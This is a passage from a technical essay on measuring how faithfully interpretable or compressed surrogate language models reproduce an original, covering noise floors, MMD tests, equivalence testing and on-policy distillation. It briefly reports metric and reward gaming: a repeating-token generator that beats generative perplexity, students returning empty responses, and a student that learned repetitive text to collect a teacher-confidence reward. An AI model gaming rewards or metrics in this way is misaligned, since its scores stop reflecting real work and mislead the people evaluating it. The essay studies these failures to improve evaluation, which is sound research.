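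Longer texts have more chances to diverge, but a constant risk per token can't explain how often the texts compared by Du and colleagues matched to the end. TinyLlama's two texts did so on 41% of school mathematics problems, where answers averaged about 170 tokens. At a constant risk per token, the share would fall to 4% on a harder set, where answers averaged 606 tokens, but it was 44%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share was 31% on the first set and 30% on the harder one. The two sets differ in more than length, and the harder one had only 50 problems, which leaves a margin of about 13 points either way, but 44% is still far above 4%. Some prompts probably contain near-ties and others hardly any, as in the case where half the prompts have an acceptance rate of 1.

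This result covers only how many texts diverge, not how far they drift afterwards. It also concerns rounding, which disturbs a model much less than an SAE or a transcoder does. A surrogate with errors large enough to change the most likely token even when it has a wide lead could diverge from its original on nearly every long text.

The *noise floor* of a fidelity test is the difference found when the original model is compared with itself. To measure it, a researcher runs the original twice on the same prompts, with the same differences in hardware, batch size and software between the two runs as there will be between the original and the surrogate in the real test. Splicing in a replacement part also changes the software, so a good control runs the replacement part and then adds back its error. The result is x̂ + (x − x̂), where x̂ is the replacement's output and x is the original part's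 output, and it equals x except for rounding. If the control's text diverges from the original's after 100 tokens on average and the surrogate's does so after 90, the surrogate's own errors explain little of the divergence.

KL also has a noise floor. Thinking Machines compared the software that generated text during reinforcement learning with the software that trained on it. In a run that corrected for the mismatch, the KL between the two stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. It fell to zero when the arithmetic matched exactly. If 0.001 is a per-token average, the KL adds up to about 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, even with no part of the model replaced.

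### After the split

Comparing two continuations token by token shows exactly where they first diverge but gives almost no information about what follows. A surrogate that recovers from a stray bracket and one that gets stuck diverge from the original at exactly the same rate. An early divergence also may not matter. If one model writes "The answer is 12" and the other writes "So the answer is 12", no token matches at the same position, but the meaning is the same.

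Du and colleagues compared agreement in text with agreement in outcome. When Qwen2.5-3B solved programming problems in BF16 and FP16, the full texts were identical on 26.2% of problems, but the programs gave the same result, pass or fail, on 97.6%. On 19 of 100 school mathematics problems, the same model was right in only one format. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the total scores, 27 and 28, differed by just one. With Llama-3.2-3B, using the prompt format it was trained on, only 2% of answers changed between right and wrong. The researchers had to test each finished answer to find these outcomes, because they could not have predicted them by counting matching tokens.

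## Comparing whole outputs and behaviour

Counting matching tokens can't show whether two models behave alike. A researcher can instead treat each model's outputs as samples from a distribution and test whether the two distributions differ, or compare how often each model shows particular behaviours. Either way, the researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter.

### Testing two sets of outputs

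Two samples of long outputs usually have no text in common, even if both came from the same model, so a test that compares them needs a measure of how similar two texts are, called a *kernel*. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models were running the released versions or altered ones. They used a simple kernel, the number of positions at which two texts have the same token.

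Their test compares the similarity within each set of outputs with the similarity between the sets. If k is the similarity of two outputs to the same prompt and E an average, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is

MMD = E[k(original, original)] + E[k(surrogate, surrogate)] − 2 E[k(original, surrogate)]

Suppose each output is a single token, with probabilities P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original and Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the surrogate. Two outputs from the original match 54% of the time, two from the surrogate match 46% of the time, and one from each match 49% of the time. The MMD is 0.54 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.02. It would be zero if the distributions were the same.

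In a finite sample, chance alone moves the MMD estimate away from zero, and a *permutation test* measures by how much. The test pools the two sets of outputs, splits them at random into two new sets, and recomputes the MMD. After perhaps 1,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of shuffled values at least as large as the real one. A researcher who can run the original model freely can instead generate both sets from it many times, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin did for their main results. The resulting MMDs show what values to expect when the model has not changed.

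They tried the test on altered models whose differences they knew. Each model continued 25 Wikipedia passages by up to 50 tokens, ten times per passage. The altered versions were either quantized or *watermarked*, which means that the software biases the choice of tokens so that it can recognise the text later. The test's median *power*, the share of trials in which it detected a real difference, was 77.4%. That median covers a wide range:

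| Model | Power against a 4-bit version | Power against an 8-bit version | False alarms, original against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, the test detected a difference no more often than its false-alarm rate, so a single run that found no difference would be almost no evidence about whether the models differ.

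Current interpretable surrogates probably have the opposite problem. The same test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 small training steps, even when the training data was code and the test text was Wikipedia. A surrogate that adds several tenths of a nat to the loss would very likely fail, but its developer already knows that it isn't identical to the original. The size of the MMD is then more useful than whether the surrogate passes, because the researcher can compare it with, for example, the MMD between the original and its own 4-bit version or a smaller model in the same family. Gao, Liang and Guestrin made this kind of comparison for one company's Llama-3 8B and found it about as far from Meta's release as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

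The kernel determines which differences count. Comparing tokens position by position makes two texts look very different if one has an extra word near the start. It can also miss real differences. If the original writes "red wine" and "green tea" each half the time, and the surrogate writes "red tea" and "green wine" each half the time, the word frequencies at each position match and the MMD is zero. A kernel can also ignore wording altogether. *AgentProv* (2026) sorts AI agents' actions by the tool chosen, and counts two outputs as similar only if they are in the same category. The MMD then equals the sum of squared differences between the category frequencies, as in the one-token example.

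A test can also use the original's probabilities, which are always available when testing a surrogate. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one output per prompt from the tested model and about 100 from the reference model, then scores each output by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. If the two models are the same, the tested model's score should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the scores for that prompt.

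### Comparing texts by what another model makes of them

Some measures compare texts through the activations they produce in a third model, so two texts with similar content can count as close even if few tokens match. *MAUVE* (2021) is the best known. It compares two sets of texts by using a fixed language model to turn each text into one vector, clustering the vectors from both sets together, and scoring how similarly the two sets are spread over the clusters. A score of 1 means identical spreads. Researchers normally use it to compare generated text with human text. To test a surrogate, they would replace the human text with the original model's outputs.

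Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, published in October, found two weaknesses in MAUVE. Its value changes with the number of texts and clusters, and had not settled even at 5,000 texts. And because the usual version takes its vector from the last token, it barely registers damage at the beginning of a text. They propose a different distance, which they compute in four steps:

1. A fixed model reads a text and produces a vector for every token.
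2. The program projects these vectors onto a random direction, which gives one number per token, and sorts the numbers.
3. It combines the sorted numbers using random weights, so that each text becomes a single number.
4. It sorts the numbers for each set of texts and measures how far apart the two sorted lists are. This is the *Wasserstein distance* in one dimension, the least movement needed to turn one set of numbers into the other.

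The final distance is the square root of the average squared result over many random directions and weights. With 5,000 texts per set, the sliced calculation took about a second, and running the texts through GPT-2 Large took 71 seconds. For an interpretable surrogate, generating the texts would take far longer than either.

Kornhardt and colleagues also checked their distance against existing human ratings of eight GPT-2 set-ups. With GPT-2 Large as the reader, its rank correlation with how human-like people found the text was 0.881, against 0.857 for MAUVE. With only eight items, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking is enough to produce that gap. With a newer reader model, the correlation was 0.952, against 0.881 for MAUVE, which suggests that the choice of reader matters at least as much as the choice of distance. As a noise floor, they report a score of 2.1 for a sample of real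 web text against other real web text. Text from a language model trained on that data scored 22.2.

Nobody appears to have applied MAUVE or the sliced distance to SAEs, transcoders or decomposed weights.

### Why perplexity under a third model is unsafe

A popular shortcut is to have a separate language model score the generated text and report the perplexity, which researchers call *generative perplexity*. Low values supposedly indicate fluent text. If G is the distribution of generated texts and R the scoring model, the average loss is

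E[−ln R(y)] = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

where H(G) is the entropy of G, a measure of how varied its texts are. The score therefore improves when G gets closer to R, but also when G becomes less varied. The best possible score goes to a model that always writes the one text that R finds most probable.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, showed that this is easy to exploit. One of their generators needs no training and simply lists the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order, over and over. GPT-2 Large scored its 1,024-token texts:

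| Source of the text | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 1.000 |
| Trained autoregressive model | 35.3 | 0.925 |
| The 400 most common tokens, repeated in order | 19.6 | 0.004 |

Once the list starts to repeat, every later token is easy to predict. Many papers report the entropy of the tokens within each text to guard against repetition, but this generator scored 5.93, higher than real text at 5.48.

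*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves that no such pair of scores can work. If both scores are computed on one output at a time, a generator with at most two different outputs can achieve any optimal trade-off between them. Kornhardt and colleagues showed the effect by gradually replacing a set of real texts with copies of a single one. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while the entropy within each text hardly changed.

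Most of this evidence comes from diffusion language models. Their developers use generative perplexity because they usually can't compute the probability that the model assigns to its own text. A surrogate provides that probability, so no third model is needed. The original model's average loss on the surrogate's text is H(Q) + KL(Q‖P), where Q is the surrogate's distribution and P is the original's. The surrogate's average loss on the same text is H(Q), and subtracting it leaves the reverse sequence-level KL. With H(Q) removed, a surrogate that falls into repetition can't improve its score by being predictable.

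### Measuring behaviour prompt by prompt

Distances between sets of texts don't reveal what changed. For that, a researcher has to name some behaviours and record them for every output.

| Behaviour | What to record | What can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether a program accepts the answer | Correct answers in a format the program misses |
| Length | Number of tokens | Outputs that stop at the token limit |
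| Ending | Whether the model ended the text itself before the limit | A limit too short even for the original |
| Repetition | Share of four-token phrases that appeared earlier in the output | Lists, code and verse, which repeat for good reason |
| Refusal | Whether the output declines the request | Outputs that decline and then answer anyway |
| Judged content | A rating or category from a person or another model | Judging errors that depend on which model wrote the text |

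Output length should be compared together with whether the output ended before the token limit. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, a surrogate that never stops on its own gets a length of 1,000 on every prompt, which may look like a modest increase over an original that averages 800.

An evaluation should also check for repetition across outputs, since a model may give the same good answer every time. Amin and colleagues had a judge model read eight outputs at once, rate each one, and group them by content. One model had a perplexity 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than another's, but its outputs were no better and less varied. It tended to repeat fluent passages. Their test used outputs generated without a prompt. To test a surrogate, an evaluator could group eight of its answers to one question in the same way and check whether they vary as much as the original model's.

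A surrogate should be compared with its original prompt by prompt, because opposite differences cancel in an average. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a benchmark. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions on which one model was right and the other wrong was 12%. The two accuracies were equal in 145 comparisons, and in 128 of these the models still got different questions right. In the most extreme case, which had 198 questions, 17% went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right, so a surrogate could match its original's accuracy and still behave differently on a third of the questions.

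Some of those changes would have happened without any compression. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers often flip between right and wrong even when the model is unchanged, because of the rounding differences that make up the noise floor. With sampling, the floor is much higher. Suppose two identical models each answer a set of prompts ten times, and each answer has a 50% chance of being right. Their success rates on each prompt will differ by about 18 percentage points on average, purely by chance. The runs that measure the floor therefore need as many outputs per prompt as the real comparison.

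To test whether the differences between two models favour one of them, Kübler and colleagues use *McNemar's test* (1947), which counts only the prompts on which the models' outcomes differ. If neither model is better, each of these prompts is equally likely to favour either one. The test is more sensitive than comparing overall accuracies because it ignores prompts that both models get right or both get wrong. If accuracy is near 50% and outcomes differ on 10% of prompts, treating the two accuracies as independent overstates the uncertainty in their difference by a factor of about 2.2. Kübler and colleagues found that an accuracy loss of 0.79 points in a quantized Llama-3.1 8B was highly significant under the paired test, and they report that the test can detect losses of 0.3 points.

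However, a surrogate that changes 17% of answers from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right easily passes McNemar's test, so a fidelity test should also report the share of changed outcomes above the noise floor.

### Checking the judge

A program can check a number or run code, but deciding whether an answer is evasive or an explanation is sound requires judgement. Researchers increasingly use another language model as the judge, and these judges vary a lot in quality. Franca and Tong used four to compare pairs of texts, and had nine people make 300 similar comparisons. The best judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking. Another judge's ranking had almost no correlation with it, because that judge repeatedly rated both texts poor and called a tie. The other three judges ranked every deliberately incoherent generator below every trained model, but this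 one did not.

This suggests two checks before any real comparison. The judge should reject texts known to be bad, and people should label a sample from both models without knowing which model wrote each text. Problems with known answers allow a third check. Amin and colleagues had their judge rate solutions to mathematics and programming problems without access to the answers or tests. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, it would rate the correct one higher 91% of the time in mathematics and 96% in programming.

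A judge's error rates should be measured separately on each model's outputs. Suppose both models refuse 10% of requests, and the judge correctly labels 90% of refusals. If it also mislabels 5% of the original's ordinary answers as refusals, it will report a refusal rate of 13.5% for the original. If the surrogate's clumsier wording raises that error rate to 10%, the judge will report 18% for the surrogate. The 4.5-point difference comes entirely from the judge. If its error rates were the same for both models, the judge could not create a difference, although it would make a real one look smaller.

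Simple scoring programs need the same care. Singh scored one model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems twice, changing only the rule that extracted the final number from the text. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A surrogate that formats its answers slightly differently from the original model could therefore appear to have lost much of its ability under one rule and almost none under another.

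### Deciding what counts as the same

Suppose the original succeeds on 100 of 200 outputs and the surrogate on 90 of 200. The difference of five points isn't statistically significant, and it would be easy to report that the surrogate performs as well as the original. But the 95% confidence interval runs from the surrogate being 5 points better to it being 15 points worse. The test failed to find a difference because it was too small. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from 45% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, takes

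(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

independent outputs from each model, and repeated answers to the same few prompts are not independent.

To show that two models are alike, a researcher has to start by assuming that they differ. The researcher states in advance the largest acceptable difference, called the *equivalence margin*, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. This procedure is called *two one-sided tests*, or TOST, and the models pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points and two models that both truly succeed half the time, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,710 outputs per model.

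Using the same prompts for both models can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, because the uncertainty then depends on how often their outcomes differ. If they differ on 20% of prompts, about 685 prompts are enough. Singh used this method to calculate requirements for a range of benchmarks. When outcomes differ on 12% of questions, the median in the published comparisons, Singh's formula gives 1,855 questions for a margin of 2 points.

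That figure is too low for the stated 80% power. When the true difference is zero, the confidence interval can extend past the margin on either side, but Singh's formula accounts for only one. At 1,855 questions the test would pass about 60% of the time, and reaching 80% takes about 2,570. This correction strengthens Singh's general point. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance.

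Very large tests can detect differences that are too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 models solved puzzles in English and in Korean. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The paper calls this "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". Whether a 10-point margin is acceptable depends on the behaviour. If the original model refuses 10% of some set of requests, a surrogate that never refuses differs from it by only 10 points.

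A researcher who finds any margin arbitrary can report the smallest one the data support, which is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this. For the surrogate with 90 successes out of 200, the smallest margin is about 13 points. Reporting that figure is less misleading than reporting "no significant difference", and it lets readers apply their own standard. No margin should be smaller than the noise floor, because the original would fail such a test against itself.

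### Behaviours that hardly ever occur

Equivalence tests work badly for rare behaviours. If a surrogate produces 300 outputs and none of them contains, say, a threat, the 95% upper limit on the rate of threats is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A rate of 1% could mean thousands of threats a day in a widely used model. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000, which is too many for a slow surrogate to generate.

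Two recent methods reduce the number of samples needed by using a second model in which the behaviour is common. *Importance sampling* generates outputs from the second model, then weights each by how much more or less probable it is under the model of interest. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used it to estimate how often models give harmful answers. The estimates from 1,000 samples per question mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

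Pernice and Aranguri proposed another method in May 2026. They took Qwen 3 4B, which rarely complies with harmful requests, and an altered version without the direction in its activations that produces refusals. At each token, they averaged the two models' scores with a weight α, where α = 0 is the altered model and α = 1 the original. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as α rose, as long as the rate was below about half. So they measured the rate where it was high enough to observe and extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate. For example, if compliance were 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line would reach about 0.03% at α = 1.

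They tested the method on requests that the model had not complied with in 100 attempts, trying to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs, and better than importance sampling. They note that the method requires a second model that shows the behaviour more often, and that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

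No published work tests either method on an interpretable surrogate. A researcher could probably make the second model by applying the same alteration to the surrogate, then estimate the rare rate separately in the original and the surrogate. They would need to check the straight line for each, since a surrogate may have faults that appear only near one end. As with the stray-bracket surrogate, importance sampling cannot reveal text that the second model never generates, whatever the weighting.

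### How much should a surrogate reproduce?

These tests don't settle what the surrogate ought to reproduce, and interpretability researchers disagree. In an exchange about SAE errors, one researcher argued that a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probability of every token, which makes KL a better measure than loss. Another doubted that SAEs need to be that faithful. In the second researcher's view, the SAE has probably lost something worth explaining if the original gives the correct token a much higher probability than the spliced model does, but a difference only over other tokens may just be noise. This researcher was torn, though, because one might also want to explain why a model is confidently wrong, and an SAE can change the way it's wrong.

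The reply was that KL is a reasonable compromise because it mostly ignores changes to tokens that the original model gives low probability. That is a good argument for fixed text, but ignoring these changes is a weakness when the surrogate generates text, as the stray-bracket surrogate shows.

The disagreement is partly about what the surrogate is for. To explain how a model adds two numbers, a researcher needs a surrogate that gets the same sums right and wrong, and its choice between "so" and "therefore" doesn't matter. A researcher who uses a surrogate to discover unknown behaviours can't list them in advance, and so needs to compare whole distributions. Comparing only a chosen behaviour is reasonable as long as the researcher chooses it before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can always find some behaviour on which the two models agree.

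Agreement on a chosen behaviour also doesn't establish that the two models produce it for the same reasons. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Surrogate Fidelity*. Their surrogates are separate open models, such as Qwen 2.5-14B, rather than spliced copies, and they stand in for a closed model such as GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders can't see. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair, the researchers first correlated how strongly the two models favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and correlated the resulting changes, to see whether the models relied on the same sentences.

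The median r², the share of variation in one model that the other accounts for, was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. It fell to 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Researchers sometimes treat similar attention patterns as a sign that two models work alike. Here the attention patterns agreed closely, with a median of 0.90, but were almost useless for predicting which deletions mattered.

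Much of the agreement in predictions arose because both models answered correctly. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for deletions, and among those whose answer was no, they were 0.41 and 0.43. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models had answered correctly, the order reversed, with about 0.2 for predictions and over 0.5 for deletions. The low figure is partly an artefact, because this selection leaves little variation in the predictions to correlate. The safest conclusion is that overall agreement in predictions overstated how similar the models were in finer respects, though this does not show that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

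These numbers don't apply to spliced surrogates, which keep much of the original's network and should be far closer to it than Qwen is to GPT-4o. The study also measured only single answers to classification questions, not generated text. But its deletion test would work on a spliced surrogate. A researcher could remove one sentence of a prompt at a time, have both models generate many answers to each version, and compare how the rate of the chosen behaviour changes. If removing a sentence stops the original from refusing but doesn't change how often the surrogate refuses, the surrogate is a poor guide to why the original refuses, even if both refuse equally often on the full prompt.

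## Training a surrogate on its own continuations

A surrogate that does well on fixed text but drifts when generating may need training on the text it generates. The excess accumulated error indicates whether this is worth the computation. If the excess is near zero, more training on ordinary text should help about as much. If it is large and rising, the surrogate keeps reaching contexts that its training text lacked. Developers of small and compressed models add those contexts to the training through *on-policy distillation*.

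### The training loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The surrogate generates continuations of a batch of prompts, with all its replacement parts active.
2. The original reads each continuation in one pass and returns its next-token distribution at every position.
3. A program computes the divergence between the two models' distributions at each position.
4. An optimiser adjusts the surrogate's trainable parts to reduce that divergence, and the next round uses text from the adjusted surrogate.

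The original model almost never writes a stray bracket, so training on its text hardly covers what should follow one. The surrogate that gets stuck on stray brackets writes many of them in its own rollouts, so training on those rollouts covers this case much better. After each stray bracket, the original's distribution favours a return to ordinary text.

The loop comes from imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, whose bounds describe how a copy's errors grow, published a remedy in 2011 called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). The copy acts, the expert labels each situation the copy reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the copy retrains on all the labels collected so far. Gu and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023 and reported less exposure bias. In the same year, Agarwal and colleagues introduced *generalized knowledge distillation*, which lets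 developers choose how much of the training text the student writes and which divergence to minimise.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes a simple current version of this training. The method can train on partial rollouts because it doesn't need a finished answer to score. *On-Policy Distillation* also quotes results from Qwen3's developers, who raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME problems to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%.

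### Which divergence to minimise

DAgger trains the copy on the expert's choices in contexts the copy generates. If the expert is a language model and the loss is cross-entropy, this amounts to minimising forward per-token KL in those contexts. Gu and colleagues minimise reverse sequence-level KL. Generalized knowledge distillation allows forward KL, reverse KL or a divergence that interpolates between them, and Thinking Machines use reverse KL at each token.

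The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student can't match the teacher everywhere. Forward KL makes the student spread probability over everything the teacher might write, so it also gives some probability to text the teacher would never write. Reverse KL penalises such text directly, but a student can score well on it without reproducing the teacher's rarer behaviours. A surrogate trained with reverse KL therefore still needs a forward KL test on text written by the original model.

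Methods that use reverse KL also differ in how far ahead they look. Gu and colleagues give each sampled token the score

r_t = ln P(y_t | y_<t) − ln Q(y_t | y_<t),

whose average is minus the reverse KL at that position. They weight a token's update by the sum of the scores from there to the end, because the token also determines which contexts come later. Without a correction for length, this sum led students to return empty responses. Thinking Machines use only the token's own score and found no benefit in looking further ahead. Liu, Lou and colleagues tested the same question in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026). They gave later tokens gradually smaller weights, at several rates of decline, and never beat the per-token version. They suspect that noise from hundreds of later tokens hides the effect of a single choice.

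Ignoring later tokens has a cost, which the stuck surrogate makes visible. Raising the raw score of token j changes the forward KL at the rate Q(j) − P(j), and the reverse KL at the rate Q(j) × [ln(Q(j)/P(j)) − KL]. For the bracket, these rates are:

| Context | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Straight after a stray bracket | 1.0 | 0.00003 |

Reverse KL gives a gradient about seven times as strong against the first bracket but almost none against the repeats. The surrogate gives the next bracket a probability so close to 1 that a small change in the scores barely alters its distribution. Counting later tokens would help, since a bracket at the start of a 1,000-token rollout would then add almost 14,000 nats to the loss instead of 6.9, and training would suppress it strongly.

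Training with forward KL on the surrogate's own text can collapse, although it looks like the better way to break the loop in this example. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student this way, the run collapsed after about 50 steps. The student's predictions became extremely spread out, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell towards zero and did not recover. Jensen–Shannon divergence was more stable but gave lower accuracy than reverse KL. A surrogate that starts close to its original might tolerate forward KL better, so a short trial of both forward and reverse KL is sensible.

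### A compressed model that could not finish its answers

The closest test of this loop on a damaged copy of a model comes from quantization. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (September 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues compressed three Qwen3 models and Falcon3-1B to averages of 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight. At 2.79 bits, half the rows of each weight matrix keep four bits per weight, and every weight in the other half is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. After simple rounding to these values, the Qwen3 models solved no problems in five mathematics and programming benchmarks.

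Chen and colleagues first trained the compressed models on fixed demonstrations, mainly by matching the full-precision models' next-token distributions. On multiple-choice benchmarks, which require no generation, the Qwen3 models recovered 86% of the full-precision score. They recovered 56% on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), where the full-precision models wrote about 130 tokens, and 27% on MATH-500, where they wrote about 410. On AMC23, with answers of about 3,200 tokens, it was only 16%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to exposure bias. The longer tasks are also harder, so the trend alone can't establish that, but the outputs of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, show how its generation failed at 2.79 bits:

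| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | MATH-500: ran out of budget | MATH-500: ended in repetition | MATH-500: accuracy | GSM8K: ran out of budget | GSM8K: ended in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 27% | 12% | 27.2% | 5% | 2% |
| Compressed, trained on fixed demonstrations | 95% | 70% | 10.4% | 32% | 30% |
| The same, then trained on its own text | 53% | 17% | 24.2% | 5% | 2% |

An answer counted as unfinished if it reached the token limit without ending. These rates come from greedy decoding on 200 problems per benchmark. The compressed and full-precision versions stopped at similar rates for the first few dozen tokens, and then their rates diverged, as expected if errors build up during generation.

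In the on-policy stage, the compressed model generated several answers to each prompt. Training combined reverse KL against a full-precision teacher with a reward for correct answers or working programs. A few hundred steps raised the average MATH-500 score across the four models and both bit widths from 35% to 70% of the full-precision score, and the average score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 66% to 91%. For Qwen3-4B at 1.88 bits, this stage took 57 GPU-hours, compared with 820 for the training on fixed demonstrations.

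To test whether more training of any kind would have worked, Chen and colleagues trained other copies on answers written by the teacher, using the same prompts and number of steps. Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits then reached 15.6% on MATH-500, compared with 24.2% for on-policy training. On-policy training scored higher in all 16 such comparisons, which covered two models, two bit widths and four benchmarks. Even with three times as many steps, the copies trained on the teacher's answers scored 8.9 to 18.1 points lower on GSM8K than the on-policy copies.

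Chen and colleagues also compared their compressed Qwen3-1.7B, trained on-policy, with versions compressed by other methods. At about 2.79 bits per weight, the strongest of the other methods kept 93% of the full-precision score on the multiple-choice benchmarks but only 58% on MATH-500, where on-policy training kept 84%. Some of the other methods used slightly more bits per weight, which makes the gap more convincing, although Chen and colleagues had to reimplement the strongest one themselves.

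Besides training the model on text from a different source, the control uses forward instead of reverse KL and has no reward for correct answers. The reward may have contributed to the drop in repetition, because the KL inside a loop of repeated phrases can be small. In a run that Chen and colleagues plotted, the KL term made up almost all of the loss, but that doesn't show how much each term changed the model's behaviour.

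The study also aimed to improve ability rather than fidelity. Trained with the larger Qwen3-1.7B as its teacher, Qwen3-0.6B scored 43.1% on GSM8K, above the 41.6% of its own full-precision version. In a surrogate, such an improvement over the original would be an error. When its own full-precision version was the teacher, the model gained 2.8 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on MATH-500, compared with 13.9 and 13.8 from the larger teacher. The 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, however, learned about as well from their own full-precision versions as from larger models. This is encouraging for interpretable surrogates, because the original model is their only proper teacher.

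A training run aimed at fidelity should leave out the reward for correct answers, because that reward would push even a perfect copy to be right more often than the original. The repair was also incomplete, since Qwen3-0.6B still ran out of budget on 53% of MATH-500 problems, about twice the rate for the full-precision model.

### When the original becomes a poorer guide

On-policy distillation relies on the original's predictions in contexts the original would not have written. Two studies from May 2026 measured how well a teacher continues from such contexts by having it finish answers that a student had started.

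In *Less is More*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student. On MATH-500, the teacher was right 65.3% of the time on its own, 62.7% after 100 tokens of the student's text, and 51.75% after 300 tokens, barely above the student's own 50.95%.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on AIME problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the student and a 32-billion-parameter one as the teacher. According to a curve fitted to the results, the teacher's accuracy falls from about 70% with no student text to about 48% after 14,000 tokens of it. When the student had first gone through on-policy distillation, the teacher's accuracy at 14,000 tokens was about 31%. The teacher's confidence, measured as the probability of its most likely token, also fell as the student's text grew longer, and stayed higher on the teacher's own text.

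Some of the decline in accuracy may instead come from the difficulty of the problems. A student still writing after 14,000 tokens is probably working on a hard problem, and a trained student may have finished the easier ones sooner. The decline came much earlier in Zhou and colleagues' test, probably because their student's answers averaged only about 1,000 tokens. After 300 tokens it had often committed to a method, whereas a reasoning model can change its method many times.

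Even when the original is less accurate, its predictions are still the right target for a surrogate, because a faithful copy shares the original's failures. But each comparison between the two gives less information. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and misses that they melt. The larger model assigned very low probability to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it.

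The same thing happens when a researcher scores rollouts without training on them. The chain rule still holds, but a low KL late in a rollout is weak evidence that the surrogate has recovered, because both models may just be following the same mistake. If a researcher is already having the original continue both models' text to find the cause of excess error, the original can also finish the answers from 100, 300 and 1,000 tokens in. The gap between its success rates on the two models' text shows how much damage the surrogate's text has done, even where the KL is low.

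Both studies also proposed remedies. Zhou and colleagues stop each rollout after about 100 tokens and train only on those tokens. Their student reached 65.85% on MATH-500, compared with 62.35% for full rollouts, and each training step was 24 times faster. KL at later positions fell by 30% to 40%, even though the student wasn't trained on those positions. However, when they trained all of this student's weights instead of small added matrices, full rollouts scored slightly higher, at 58.2% compared with 56.2%.

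The short rollouts look worse when judged by fidelity. The student trained on them wrote answers averaging about 460 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 1,210. The student trained on full rollouts averaged 1,480, which is closer to the teacher's length. At the tokens where student and teacher still disagreed most, the student's top choice matched the teacher's 41.9% of the time after short rollouts and 45.7% after full ones. A researcher can still start with short rollouts, while the surrogate's later text is too poor to learn from, and lengthen them as it improves.

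Zhou and colleagues also tried training only on the 100 tokens with the highest KL in each full rollout. These tokens accounted for about 93% of the total KL, but accuracy reached only 53.35%. High KL is therefore a poor criterion for choosing which tokens to train on.

Liu and colleagues keep the long rollouts and add a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident at the next position. They apply it where the student is uncertain, comparing the teacher's confidence after each of the student's eight most likely tokens. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six benchmarks from 45.8% to 48.4%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, it helped most with a limit of 39,000 tokens and lowered the scores with a limit of 3,000. When they made the reward ten times stronger, the student learned to write repetitive text, which keeps the teacher confident. This remedy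 is unsuitable for surrogates because even a perfect copy of the original would gain reward by changing its behaviour.

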